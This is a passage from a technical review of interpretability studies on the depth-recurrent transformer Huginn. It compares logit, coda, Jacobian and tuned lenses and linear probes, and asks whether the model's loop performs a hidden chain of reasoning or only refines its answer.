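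Once the states settle, each layer's behaviour settles too. For the attention pattern S of a given layer, Blayney and colleagues prove that

```
‖S(X_t) − S(X_(t−1))‖  ≤  L · (2Bκ / √d) · ‖X_t − X_(t−1)‖
```

X_t is the layer's input in iteration t, B is an upper limit on its size, and κ measures the size of the layer's attention weights. L is a constant and d is the dimension of the attention head. The weights are the same in every iteration, so the change in attention can't exceed a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Once the input stops changing, R4 attends to the same positions in every later iteration. R3 has different weights and receives a different input, so its attention pattern can be entirely different.

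This explanation accounts well for two features of Lu and colleagues' results. The swings repeat every four layers because the state visits the same four points, and they persist with more iterations because those points remain distinct. A lens that fits the point after R3 need not fit the one after R4.

It also undermines the test that Lu and colleagues started with. They looked for smooth convergence from layer to layer, but a model that is only refining its answer can settle perfectly and still fail that test, so failing it is not evidence of a latent chain of thought. A fairer test compares each block with itself across iterations, R3 with R3 and R4 with R4.

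The fixed points don't explain why the logit lens can't read R4 in particular. The same mathematics would apply if the unreadable block were R2.

Settling also takes time, so readings from the first few iterations predate the cycle. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured how quickly tokens settle in a 57-million-parameter model built like Huginn and trained with an average of eight iterations. The average divergence between the output probabilities of successive iterations fell from 0.39 at the second iteration to 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. Half of the tokens had settled by the sixth, but about 10 per cent were still changing at the eighth. Spaces settled first and content words last. These results come from one training run, and Huginn is about 60 times larger, so the exact numbers may not carry over to it.

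Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Huginn's states to pick the right answer to science questions. Accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first ten iterations and then levelled off. Late changes can still matter. In one of the three questions that Lu and colleagues printed, the top token under the coda lens after R4 was "5" at iteration 8 and "6" at iteration 16.

### Why did Wang and Reid find R4 readable?

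Wang and Reid also applied the plain logit lens to Huginn with 16 iterations, but on ordinary prose. They gave the model eight chat prompts and let it write up to 128 tokens in reply to each, always choosing the top-ranked token. They then read every layer at every position.

From the fourth iteration to the last, the lens's top token matched the next token Huginn generated at 15 to 25 per cent of positions. The match rate rose to 63 per cent in what Wang and Reid call the final coda state. In the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B, it never passed 9 per cent between layers 8 and 40. Huginn's repeated layers are thus unusually readable for the middle of a model, though the lens's top token still differs from the generated token at least three-quarters of the time.

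The average probability that the lens assigned to the next token stayed between 0.02 and 0.045 through the same layers and reached 0.47 in the coda. A random guess among Huginn's 65,536 tokens would have a probability of about 0.000015. Within each iteration, the probability was highest at the last block, R4.

This appears to conflict directly with Lu and colleagues, who found that R4 was the one block where the logit lens failed. The two studies differ in several ways that could matter:

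| | Lu and colleagues | Wang and Reid |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 sums with short answers | 8 chat prompts and their replies |
| Position | Last position of the prompt | Every position |
| Score | Average rank of the predicted token, and share of numeric tokens in the top five | Share of top-token matches, and average probability of the next token |
| Logit lens after R4 | Worst of the four blocks | Highest probability of the four blocks |

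An off-by-one error in Wang and Reid's layer numbers could explain most of the conflict. A shift of one place in either direction would move their peak to R3 or to the next R1, both of which Lu and colleagues found readable. One sign of such an error is that Wang and Reid number the final coda state 66, although by their own formula the first coda layer is 66 and the second is 67.

The 63 per cent match suggests that only the description is wrong. After the second coda layer, applying the logit lens is the same as running the model's last step, so it should match every token Huginn generates. A 63 per cent match fits a state one layer earlier, although counting positions inside the prompt could also have lowered it. The other numbers follow the formula. The iteration ends Wang and Reid list, such as 5, 33 and 49, all fall on R4.

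Lu and colleagues are also unlikely to have mislabeled the blocks. The coda normally receives only R4's output, and the coda lens works best at the block they label R4.

Normalisation is harder to check. Lu and colleagues apply the output head's normalisation before the unembedding. For Huginn, Wang and Reid write only "unembed". Leaving out the normalisation could change the ranks, as explained earlier, but the papers don't show whether this happened. An appendix to Wang and Reid's paper gives the same formula for the logit lens as for the Jacobian lens. This looks like a misprint, because in their worked Huginn example the same word has a probability of 0.88 under the Jacobian lens and 0.06 under the logit lens.

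Software differences could also play a part. Wang and Reid used a newer version of the library that runs Huginn and had to patch the model's code to load it. But the patched model wrote fluent, sensible replies, so the patch can't have damaged it badly. The random starting state is also an unlikely cause, since Huginn tends to reach the same state from different starts.

Differences in the text and the scores are a more promising way to reconcile the results. Prose contains many tokens that are easy to predict, such as "the" after "one of", while Lu and colleagues tested a single position where Huginn usually gets the answer wrong. R4 could store common words in a form that the output head can read and digits in another form.

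The scores also react differently to failures. Wang and Reid saved only the top eight tokens at each position and counted everything else as zero, so missing by one place and missing by 30,000 places count the same. In an average rank, the second miss dominates. Some invented numbers show what this can do. Suppose that the lens finds the right token at 20 per cent of positions after both blocks:

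```
            probability     rank when     average        average
            when right      wrong         probability    rank
after R3    0.15            10            0.030          8
after R4    0.22            20,000        0.044          16,000
```

R4 is the more readable block by average probability but much less readable by average rank, so both studies could be right about the same model.

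That would reconcile the scores, but only if nearly all of the arithmetic answers are among the positions where the reading after R4 fails. Neither study tests this, so the conflict is unresolved. Running Lu and colleagues' 100 sums through Wang and Reid's software, and scoring both blocks by rank and by probability, would do much to settle it.

### Does training with random iteration counts make the states readable?

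Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn's states are readable at every depth because training stopped the recurrence at many different depths. The loss could therefore push the states towards a readable form in every iteration, much as per-loop supervision does in Ouro. They conclude that a readable state does not prove that a model was explicitly supervised at that depth.

Logan's experiments support part of this, showing that training with random iteration counts helps a model produce sensible output wherever it stops. He trained two versions of an even smaller model on simple children's stories, one always with four iterations and the other with a random number averaging four. He then tested both at several depths and measured the average loss, which is lower for better predictions. The fixed version had a loss of 1.97 at four iterations, 6.01 at one and 2.50 at sixteen. A loss of 1.97 means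 giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 7, and a loss of 6.01 means about 1 in 400. The random version had a loss of 1.886 at four iterations and 1.883 at both eight and sixteen.

But Logan's model also has a coda, and his losses measure the coda's output. Wang and Reid's explanation has the same gap. Training with random iteration counts makes the state after R4 readable through the two coda layers, not directly by the output head. Lu and colleagues' coda-lens results are what this predicts, with nearly all numeric tokens after R4. This training only indirectly encourages states that the plain logit lens can read, and none of its random stopping points falls after R1, R2 or R3.

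If the indirect pressure is strong enough to matter, it should be strongest in the state after R4, which is closest to the output. Wang and Reid found that readability peaks there, as expected, but Lu and colleagues found that the readout fails at the same block. How well the explanation holds up depends on which measurement is right.

Fixed points also explain part of Wang and Reid's results more simply. If the state after each block has nearly stopped changing by the fourth iteration, the logit lens must give nearly the same score in every later one, so the output head's training isn't needed to explain why the scores stay level through the sixteenth iteration. The height of that level, 15 to 25 per cent compared with 9 per cent or less for Qwen, still needs an explanation. Training with random iteration counts could be the cause, but the two models also differ in size, training data and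 design, and Huginn's use of one matrix for both input and output tokens could have a similar effect. Separating these causes would require two otherwise identical models, one trained with a fixed iteration count and the other with random counts, and a logit-lens reading after each of the four blocks.

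## Do intermediate results appear before the final answer in Huginn?

Lu and colleagues read Huginn's states mainly to find out whether it computes an intermediate result before the answer. They found little sign that it does. On sums such as (2 * 3) + 1, the intermediate result and the answer rose together in the vocabulary ranking during the first few iterations, whereas in a latent chain of thought the intermediate result should have risen first. But the test was weak, and one of their own observations suggests the opposite.

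### The test on 67 sums

Lu and colleagues went back to the full set of 2,000 one-digit problems and kept a question only if it met three conditions:

- Huginn answered it correctly.
- The answer and any intermediate result were single digits, so each was one token.
- The answer differed from the intermediate result, since otherwise both would follow the same curve.

Only 67 questions remained. The prompt again asked for only the final answer, but it had four new worked examples, all with single-digit answers: (5 + 1) + 1 = 7, (2 + 5) - 1 = 6, (6 - 4) + 5 = 7 and (2 + 4) - 1 = 5.

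In each of the 16 iterations, Lu and colleagues recorded the ranks of three tokens at the last position of the prompt: the intermediate result, the answer and, as a baseline, the word "the". They used the logit lens after R3 and the coda lens after R4, and averaged the ranks over the 67 questions.

Under both lenses, the average ranks of the two digits fell quickly in the early iterations. At no point was the intermediate result prominent while the answer was not. An appendix plots the remaining blocks under each lens, and Lu and colleagues saw no sign of a latent chain of thought there either.

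### The rank reversal near iteration 6

Lu and colleagues make two claims about the order of the two digits that seem to conflict. They write that the answer consistently ranks ahead of the intermediate result, but then report a "rank reversal" between the two at around iteration 6 in most examples. They suggest that the model may be re-evaluating the answer based on intermediate results, and leave the matter to future work.

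Both statements can be true if the first is about averages and the second about individual questions. The figure that goes with them plots averages over all 67 questions, so it can't show what happens in most of them. Some invented ranks for a single iteration show how far the two can diverge:

```
                      intermediate result    answer
57 questions                    3              8
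10 questions                3,000              5
average over all 67           450              7.6
```

Here the intermediate result is ahead in 57 of the 67 questions, yet the answer is far ahead on average.

Lu and colleagues don't state which digit led before the reversal, but for the coda lens we can infer it from how they chose the questions. After the last R4, the coda lens gives the model's own output, and Huginn answered all 67 questions correctly, so the final answer must rank first at iteration 16. If the digits swapped places only once, the intermediate result ranked above the final answer before iteration 6 and below it afterwards, which is the order expected from a latent chain of thought.

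Refinement would often produce the same order. Suppose Huginn first determines that the next token is a digit, and only later which digit. The ten digits would reach the top of the list in an arbitrary order, and then the right one would move past the others. Any particular wrong digit would start ahead of the right one in about half of the questions, whether or not it was the intermediate result. With 67 questions, there would be 33 or 34 reversals on average, and chance could easily raise the number to about 40. "Most examples" could mean 36 questions, which would be no evidence, or 65, which would be hard to explain by chance.

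The timing fits this explanation. The printed coda-lens lists after R4 contained no digits at iteration 1 and only digits at iteration 8, and iteration 6 falls between the two.

Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, draw a distinction that helps separate the two processes. They followed Huginn and Ouro on multiple-choice questions and split each change in the candidates' scores into a common part, which raises or lowers all candidates together, and a contrast part, which changes the preference among them. Scores often kept changing after the leading candidate already matched the final one, as one would expect of a model refining its answer. The contrast part could also make up a growing share of the changes while the changes became smaller.

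In the sums, the early fall in both ranks could come almost entirely from all ten digits gaining on ordinary words. In that case, it would not show the order of the calculation. A reversal between two digits is different because it changes which one is predicted as more likely. Ranking the ten digits only against each other would remove their shared gain and show how often, and for how long, the intermediate result was ahead.

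### What the test could have missed

Lu and colleagues leave open the possibility that Huginn has a latent chain of thought, which they write may be more subtle or distributed than their tools can detect. They recommend activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another run and checks whether the output changes. They do not raise the objections below.

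The word "the" is a poor baseline. After four sums with single-digit answers, any digit should outrank it, so the comparison shows only that the lens ranks digits above an ordinary word. A digit unrelated to the sum, such as "9" in (2 * 3) + 1, would be a better control.

Comparing the intermediate result with an unrelated digit isn't enough when the question already contains that result, because its high rank could come from copying alone. In (4 - 2) + 3, for example, the 2 is both an operand and the result of the first step. The three conditions do not exclude such cases, which could be common. If the problems use the digits 0 to 9 and the operations +, - and * equally often, a count of all combinations shows that about half of the problems with two different single-digit results have an intermediate result that is also one of the three digits in the question.

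In models other than Huginn, copies of the question's digits reach the last position. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Ouro and two ordinary Qwen models. On prompts that differed only in their numbers, such as bare additions, a probe recovered both operands with 96 to 100 per cent accuracy.

Merin had the opposite difficulty with word problems, where the digit was present but hard to find. Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in one digit, so any difference between the later states had to come from that digit. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, a probe that used the differences between copies identified the digit 92 to 97 per cent of the time. A probe that saw one prompt at a time was right only 15 to 23 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A failed reading at the last position is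 therefore weak evidence that a number is absent, even when the model only had to copy it. It is uncertain how far this applies to Huginn's sums, because they are closer to the bare additions and a lens isn't a trained probe.

The curves also have only one point per iteration, so they would not show the order of two steps that happen within the same iteration. One of Wang and Reid's examples suggests that Huginn can work this fast. They gave it the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", and the Jacobian lens ranked "Tokyo" first by iteration 2 or 3. Reaching Tokyo takes two steps, from sushi to Japan and from Japan to its capital, unless the model has learned to associate sushi directly with Tokyo. The Jacobian lens can also show an answer slightly before the model reaches it, as explained earlier.

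For the sums, a direct check would be to look for "6" after R1 and then "7" after R3 in the same iteration. Lu and colleagues plot each block separately, so their plots don't show this order.

The choice of questions may have weakened the test too. Under the same assumption about digits and operations, about 370 of the 2,000 problems would have two different single-digit results. Huginn's 67 correct answers would then be a success rate of 18 per cent, and answering with random digits would get about 37 right. If Huginn solved some of these problems and guessed the rest, around half of the 67 could be lucky guesses. A lens would find no calculation in those questions, and including them in the average would make any order in the others harder to see.

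The readings also cover only the last position of the prompt, so they could miss the 6 if Huginn computes it at the closing bracket and retrieves it from there when needed.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports that other looped models, trained on tasks with known intermediate values, also gave right answers without showing readable steps. In one type of model, the output readout recovered many of those values only weakly, especially in the early passes, but the probability of the correct final answer became high near the end. Such a model, like Huginn on its sums, may have reached the answer by another route, or it may have stored the steps in a form that its output head doesn't read.

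The result is evidence against a simple account of hidden reasoning in which Huginn performs one operation per iteration and keeps each result at the last position in a form that the output head can read. If Huginn had answered most of the 67 questions this way, with several iterations between the steps, the averages should have shown a delay. They provide much weaker evidence about faster calculations or results stored in another form.

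### Do more iterations replace written working?

Lu and colleagues also looked for hidden steps indirectly, using Huginn's scores on GSM8K. If the loop can replace written reasoning, more iterations should help the model solve word problems without written steps. They gave Huginn eight example problems with only the final number as each answer, told it to answer immediately, and varied the number of iterations from 4 to 256.

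*Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports Huginn's accuracy on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions at four of the same settings. These scores are so much higher that Huginn was almost certainly writing out its working.

| Iterations | Answer only (per cent correct) | Probably with written working (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11 | not tested |
| 8 | 4.47 | 26.7 |
| 16 | 4.78 | 38.2 |
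| 32 | 4.93 | 39.1 |
| 64 | 4.70 | 39.7 |
| 128 | 4.93 | not tested |
| 256 | 4.62 | not tested |

When Huginn answered without showing its working, its accuracy on a test of 1,319 questions rose from 3.11 per cent (41 correct) at 4 iterations to 4.93 per cent (65 correct) at 32, then stayed flat. From 8 iterations onwards, the number of correct answers varied between 59 and 65, which is no more variation than chance would produce.

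Lu and colleagues compare these scores with Huginn's results when it writes out its reasoning, which are 24.87 per cent under strict scoring and 38.13 per cent under flexible scoring. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring takes the number from elsewhere in the reply. The two methods gave identical results in the answer-only test, where a reply should contain only a number.

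The comparison probably understates the benefit of writing out the steps. Lu and colleagues list scores of 24.87 and 38.13 under 64 iterations, but Geiping and colleagues report the same scores at 32 iterations, apparently from a test without worked examples. The higher scores given at the start, 35 and 42 per cent, come from a test with eight worked examples, so they are more comparable to the answer-only test, which also used eight.

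In the table, going from 8 to 16 iterations raised the score with written working by 11.5 percentage points and the answer-only score by 0.3. So the later iterations do useful computation, but nearly all of the benefit appears when the model can break the problem into written steps. This may be because the extra iterations make each short step more reliable but don't let the model combine the steps into a longer hidden calculation. The two sets of scores come from different prompts and software, so the exact sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

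Even so, a low score is only indirect evidence about what happens inside the model. Huginn may compute an intermediate result correctly and then fail to use it, or make a mistake later on. A model that reasoned in hidden steps and got each one right half the time, independently of the others, would solve about 6 per cent of four-step problems, which is close to Huginn's actual score.

The plateau isn't decisive either. Few GSM8K problems need more than eight steps, so a model that performed one step per iteration could finish most of them by the eighth iteration. Any further gain would have to come from more reliable steps.

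A large improvement would not have proved that the model reasons in steps either. Merin tested the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro on GSM8K with direct answers, and its accuracy rose from 6.5 per cent after one loop to 23 per cent after four. Nearly all of the gain came at the second loop, which also improved scores on tests that involve no arithmetic. The second loop may therefore have made the model better at predicting text in general, rather than at multi-step calculation in particular.

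### A wrong digit that becomes right

In a 30-hour student research project, written up as BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, von Busch found a clearer change late in the loop. The prompt contained an instruction to return only a number, one worked example (123 + 345 = 468) and the question 732 + 359. Huginn ran 32 iterations for each output token, and von Busch applied the coda lens after R4 to read the top token at each iteration.

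Huginn gave the correct answer, 1091. For the third token, the reading changed from "0" at iteration 22 to "9" at iteration 23, and the probability of "9" then grew until the last iteration. Von Busch notes that with only 16 iterations, Huginn would have output "0" and got the sum wrong.

This example also shows a limit of the 67-question test. Lu and colleagues ran 16 iterations and kept only correct answers, so a sum that Huginn first gets right at iteration 23 would have been excluded. Their sample therefore favours questions that Huginn answers early, which leave the fewest iterations for separate steps to appear.

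The change from "0" to "9" supports refinement because both tokens are guesses at the tens digit of the sum. A chain of steps would need an intermediate result that leads to the "9". In ordinary column addition, that result would be 8, from 3 + 5 in the tens column, which the carry from 2 + 9 turns into 9. An "8" at the top before the "9" would therefore have suggested a chain of steps. The "0" isn't used to calculate the tens digit. It is the hundreds digit, which Huginn had just written, so it looks more like a repetition than a partial result.

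Huginn may still have computed hidden intermediate steps. If a chain of such steps finished at iteration 23, the top token could change in the same way, with the "8" and the carry ranked lower or in a form that the lens doesn't decode. The example shows that Huginn needed the extra iterations, but the top tokens don't show what those iterations computed.

A logic question in the same write-up has a similar problem. Its premises are that each dog is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous and Elf is a dog, and the question is whether Elf is herbivorous. Over 16 iterations, the probability moved towards "False", the correct answer. The natural intermediate result is "carnivore", but for this prompt BlueDot Impact mentions only the shift to the right answer. Huginn could also have taken a shortcut by reversing the answer to the worked example, which has the same structure but includes a "not".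 The example's question is whether a cat is *not* herbivorous, and its answer is "True".

The coda lens also showed the word "adding" on a question about a bakery that sold 13 cakes in the morning and 47 in the afternoon. "Adding" is not an intermediate result. It may mean that the state represents which operation to use, or it could just reflect the topic of the question, like the "answering" that the coda lens gave after the early blocks in Lu and colleagues' sums.

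von Busch reports the same shift from wrong to right across arithmetic and logic tasks, and describes the findings as preliminary. The write-up discusses only three prompts in detail and gives no count of how often the shift occurred. It establishes that Huginn sometimes corrects itself late in the loop, but the frequency of such corrections remains unknown.

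## Do fitted lenses find what the output head misses?

In Huginn, the Jacobian lens seems mostly to give higher probability to words that the output head already detects weakly. In Wang and Reid's example, the prompt asks for a description of a big match without naming the sport. Where Huginn describes the stadium as alive and "pulsating with the", both lenses pick out "excitement", but the Jacobian lens gives it a far higher probability.

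The same prompt gave a different result in the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B. The Jacobian lens gave "football" a probability of 0.54 in a state where the logit lens showed almost only punctuation. Wang and Reid chose these positions as typical cases, so the examples don't measure how common the difference is.

Nobody appears to have published a tuned lens for Huginn. The earlier readings of looped models that Wang and Reid list all use the fixed output head, with or without the coda. The tuned-lens results so far come from models that repeat their layers only two to six times.

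### What tuned lenses show in smaller loops

Kapl and colleagues trained looped models in three sizes, each matched to an ordinary model that executes the same number of layers:

| Size of the ordinary model | Layers in prelude, repeated stack and coda | Iterations | Layer executions | Parameters of the looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 4, 12, 4 | 2 | 32 | 244 million |
| 1.7 billion | 4, 8, 4 | 2 | 24 | 1.17 billion |
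| 3 billion | 10, 8, 10 | 2 | 36 | 2.45 billion |

Kapl and colleagues then stopped each model after every possible number of layers and used a lens to predict the next token from the hidden state at that point. They ran the whole test once with the logit lens and once with the tuned lens. It covered 19 short tasks, such as translating a word from English to German or naming a person's occupation, and each prompt contained ten worked examples. The shortened model generated up to five tokens, and its score was the word overlap with the correct answer.

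In their check, untrained translators reproduced the logit lens exactly, so any gap between the two sets of scores comes from the trained correction and not from a fault in the code that extracts the states. The check can't show whether the correction uncovers an answer that the state already holds or helps to work it out. Kapl and colleagues similarly note that the readings measure how accessible a prediction is and don't identify the layers that compute it.

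The study reports the scores only as curves, without giving numbers or comparing the two lenses in the text, so it contributes a careful method more than a finding. These models also run only two iterations, which leaves little room for a sequence of steps to unfold across iterations.

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, describes its results in words. It compares four models with 24 layer executions each. The first is an ordinary transformer. The second runs a stack of four layers six times, and the third runs four layers four times between a prelude and a coda. The fourth is a depth-grown model, which starts training with few layers, and the researchers add more by duplicating those in the middle. Its 24 layers run once each, as in the ordinary transformer.

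One of the tests was a small puzzle about variables, such as

```
a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?
```

With a tuned lens on the intermediate states, accuracy levelled off at an earlier layer in the ordinary model than in the three looped and grown models. On GSM8K, the lens's top five tokens in the late layers also overlapped less with the final top five in those three models than in the ordinary one.

This result is more convincing because the tuned lens is biased towards the final prediction, yet its translators still couldn't recover that prediction until late in the looped models. The later layers must therefore compute something that a single affine map can't. Translators are usually trained on general text, and one trained on such puzzles might recover the prediction sooner.

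But late improvement is not specific to looping, since the grown model showed it too. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) had already reported, using its own version of the test, that two kinds of grown model improved up to the last layer, while the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18.

Late improvement does not mean better answers either. Averaged over the group's simple reasoning tasks, the model that looped four layers six times got 33.8 per cent right, and the ordinary model got 34.6 per cent.

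Iterative refinement and a latent chain of thought would both produce a curve that rises late. Telling them apart would require tracking the intermediate result as well, but the paper reports accuracy only on the final answer. In the puzzle above, a model that works in steps might first rank "a" highly, because c equals a, and only then "3".

### How far can a Jacobian lens see in Huginn?

A Jacobian lens on Huginn reads reliably only in the one or two iterations before its target. Wang and Reid first fitted a single lens to the model's final state, as they would for an ordinary transformer, and found that it could not read earlier iterations. They then fitted lenses with targets at the ends of the fourth, eighth and twelfth iterations. On the sushi prompt from the previous section, each lens ranked "Tokyo" first just before its own target:

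| Target of the lens | Iterations in which "Tokyo" ranked first |
|---|---|
| End of the fourth iteration | 2 to 3 |
| End of the eighth | 7 |
| End of the twelfth | 10 to 11 |
| End of the sixteenth, after the coda | 14 to 15 |

The iteration numbers in the right-hand column appear to start at zero, because counting from zero makes each range end in the target's own iteration. Iterations 2 and 3 would then be the third and fourth passes through the loop. The text below uses Wang and Reid's numbering.

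All four lenses were applied to the same run of Huginn, so the window moves because of the lens, not because of a change in the model. Wang and Reid conclude that the model has computed "Tokyo" by iteration 2 or 3 and that the answer stays readable through all 16 iterations. The four windows in the table cover only seven of those iterations, but a later set of lenses with a target in every iteration supports the general claim on other prompts.

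The early date is only the latest point at which "Tokyo" could have entered the state. It could have been there sooner, because the first lens targets the end of iteration 3 and can decode states only one or two iterations earlier. The readings also don't show whether "Japan" came first, because Wang and Reid report only when "Tokyo" became readable.

A second prompt, about the currency of the country that is home to the Eiffel Tower, comes closer to showing an intermediate result. "French" became readable by iteration 3, and the model needs to find the country before it can name the currency. However, "French" could equally be the first word of the answer "French franc", and Wang and Reid describe it as the answer.

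These lenses also bear on the conflict over R4. A lens with its target at the end of an iteration converts a state into the form of R4's output, then applies the output head without the coda. Lu and colleagues found that the output head gave odd words instead of digits when applied to R4's output. But three lenses of this kind ranked "Tokyo" first, which suggests that R4's output has a direction for "Tokyo" that the output head can read. This fits the idea that R4 stores ordinary words, but not digits, in a form the output head can read.

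If so, the same lenses would probably do badly on sums such as (2 * 3) + 1. One remedy would be to stop Huginn after, say, the eighth iteration and use the coda's output as the target. Wang and Reid placed a target after the coda only for the last iteration.

### When Italy hardly appears

Huginn did worse on Wang and Reid's two versions of a riddle about a country shaped like a boot. With the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the expected words became readable late and only weakly. For a chat question about the boot-shaped country's currency before 2002, Huginn answered that it "was the Euro" instead of the lira.

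For the chat question, the search for Italy used a stricter method than ranking. Each token has a lens direction, the direction in the state that promotes that token at the target. The method rebuilds a state as a sum of these directions, adding one token at a time and choosing the one that best matches the part of the state not yet rebuilt. A token counts as present if it is among the first 25 chosen and its weight is more than 5 per cent of the size of the state.

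"Italy", "Italian", "lira" and "lire" together counted as present only five times across all positions in the text and all 67 virtual layers before the last. Changing the number of tokens and the minimum weight never raised the count above nine. Wang and Reid conclude that the country never entered the readable part of the state, so the obvious association between 2002, currency and the euro prevailed.

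The word's absence is suggestive because the answer depends on that intermediate result. But this is only one riddle, and Huginn may not connect Italy with a boot. The method could also have missed a word that the state contains, since even with 50 tokens, the rebuilt states accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variance in Huginn's actual states.

### Does Huginn store an answer or keep recomputing it?

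Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every iteration, so "Tokyo" could stay readable either because the state stores the answer once the model has found it or because the model keeps rebuilding the answer from the prompt. Wang and Reid tested this by changing the injected input partway through a run without editing the state directly.

One experiment weakened the input by multiplying it by a factor α from a chosen iteration onwards. If the state stored the answer, weakening the input late should have little effect. At α = 0.75, Huginn still produced the same next token for seven or eight of the eight prompts, depending on when the weakening began. At α = 0.25 or below, it did so for none of them, even when only the last four of the 16 iterations received the weaker input.

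The lens shows how quickly the answer goes. When Wang and Reid removed the input entirely from iteration 8 onwards, the median rank of the answer changed as follows:

```
up to iteration 7      11
iteration 8            2,749
later iterations       about 40,000
```

A rank of 40,000 is no better than chance.

On its own, this is weak evidence against storage. Huginn never ran without its input during training, so removing the input could damage the state in ways that destroy a stored answer. The lens could also fail on such unusual states, since Wang and Reid fitted it to normal runs.

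Their other experiment avoids both problems because the model always receives a normal input. They used three pairs of prompts, with the prompts in each pair equal in length and different in one word. Partway through a run on one prompt, they switched the injected input to that of the other, in both directions and from several starting points. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the switch came at iteration 12, with four iterations left. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

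Wang and Reid infer that Huginn continuously recomputes the content from the injected input and has a memory of only about two iterations. Their Jacobians are consistent with this. The prelude's average influence on a later state is about the same at any distance, with a normalised size of 0.26 to 0.37 for the first prelude layer and 0.54 to 0.77 for the second. But the influence of a state inside the loop falls below 0.06 within four or five iterations.

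Blayney and colleagues took a related measurement from the learned matrix that merges the old state with the input. They calculated the spectral radius of the part that acts on the old state. The spectral radius is the factor by which each repeated multiplication shrinks or enlarges a state in the long run, and for Huginn it is 0.24. If nothing else acted on the state, two iterations would leave about 0.24², or 6 per cent, of it. This is consistent with a short memory, though Blayney and colleagues caution that the simple picture doesn't strictly hold for Huginn, because its layers rescale the state.

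Huginn's training would also lead us to expect the result of the switch, because it teaches the model to reach much the same state from any start. After a switch, the old state is in effect another starting point, and the remaining iterations move it towards the state for the new prompt. The experiment shows that a stored answer can't persist when the input changes, but in an undisturbed run the state could still carry the answer forward while the input keeps supporting it.

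Even with recomputation, later iterations seem to build on what earlier ones have produced. If each iteration solved the problem from scratch, the new answer should have appeared one iteration after the switch, but it took up to four. Some of that delay could also come from clearing out the old answer.

A memory of two iterations would be enough for a short latent chain of thought, in which each iteration uses the previous result. It would be a problem for longer calculations that need an early result much later. In (2 * 3) + (4 * 5), for example, the model would have to keep rebuilding the 6 while it worked out the 20, or compute both at the same time.

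### One lens can serve every iteration

Wang and Reid found that lenses at the same distance from their targets match almost perfectly, so a lens fitted once can be reused along the loop if its target moves with it. Covering all of Huginn therefore doesn't require a separate fit for every iteration, even though each lens covers so little of the run.

Joining several short lenses to make one with a longer range does not work well in Huginn. For a single prompt, multiplying the Jacobians of two successive stretches gives the Jacobian of the whole stretch exactly. For averages over many prompts, this can fail completely. Suppose that on half of the prompts, two successive iterations both leave some entry of the state unchanged, and on the other half both reverse its sign:

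```
                   first iteration    second iteration    both together
half of prompts           1                  1                  1
other half               -1                 -1                  1
average                   0                  0                  1
```

The averages of the two iterations multiply to 0, but the true average over both is 1.

Wang and Reid compared multiplied lenses with directly fitted ones. The cosine similarity between them was 0.69 to 0.95 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.25 to 0.84 in Huginn, where it was higher for states closer to the point where the two lenses met. Huginn's successive iterations evidently depend on the prompt in related ways, and averaging over each iteration separately loses that relationship. A lens that spans several of Huginn's iterations therefore has to be fitted directly, and even then it is unreliable beyond about two iterations.

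### A false impression that content builds up

Wang and Reid at first found that more concepts became readable over Huginn's iterations, but this trend came from where they had placed the lens targets. They report it as a warning to others who use these lenses.

In the example, Huginn correctly answered a question about what the largest land animal eats. Wang and Reid counted words from the reply and related words, such as "food" and "tree", at every layer and position. With targets only at the ends of iterations 4, 8, 12 and 16, the count rose steadily with depth. It looked as if the model was accumulating results, as a latent chain of thought might.

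The later states, however, were closer to their lenses' targets than the earlier states were, and a Jacobian lens works better when its target is close. Wang and Reid fitted 12 more lenses so that every iteration ended in a target and no state was more than one iteration away from a target. With these lenses, the number of times a related word appeared among the top eight tokens rose from 638 to 1,622, and the number of layers with no related words fell from 32 to zero.

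With the stricter method used for Italy, the count was 5 at the first iteration. It stayed between 31 and 44 for eleven consecutive iterations in the middle of the run, with no steady rise, then jumped to 92 in the last stretch, which includes the coda. The readable content therefore increases mainly in the first few iterations and again just before the output. The plateau between them fits the earlier evidence that Huginn's states settle into a repeating cycle.

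With evenly spaced targets, the count still rises within each iteration and drops at the start of the next, because each block is closer to the target than the one before. A Jacobian lens of this kind therefore can't show whether R3 holds more readable content than R1. The swings that Lu and colleagues found from block to block have a different source, because the logit lens and the coda lens each apply a single map at every block.

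### What do trained classifiers find?

Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes on Huginn's states without using the output head. The probes' accuracy rose for about ten iterations on science questions from ARC-Easy, limited to those with four possible answers.

For each question, they ran the frozen model four times, once with each answer added to the text. They then averaged the state at a given virtual layer over all tokens, normalised it and took its dot product with a learned weight vector to get a score. The probe chose the answer with the highest score. They trained a separate probe for each virtual layer, using the correct answers to the training questions as labels, and tested it on new questions.

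Blayney and colleagues interpret the rise in accuracy as gradual refinement of the model's inner representation.

The probes avoid some of the lenses' problems. They don't depend on directions that the output head can read, and they are trained to predict the right answer, so they can pick up information that the model fails to use in its own prediction. A probe for Huginn also has only 5,280 weights and one offset, so it can do far less calculation of its own than a tuned lens, whose translators would each have millions of parameters.

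However, the probes reveal less about what the model is doing. The candidate answer is already in the text, so a probe only has to detect whether the question and answer belong together. Averaging over all tokens also hides where in the text that information is located. And because the probes test only for the correct answer, a chain of hidden steps and a steadily improving guess could produce the same rising curve.

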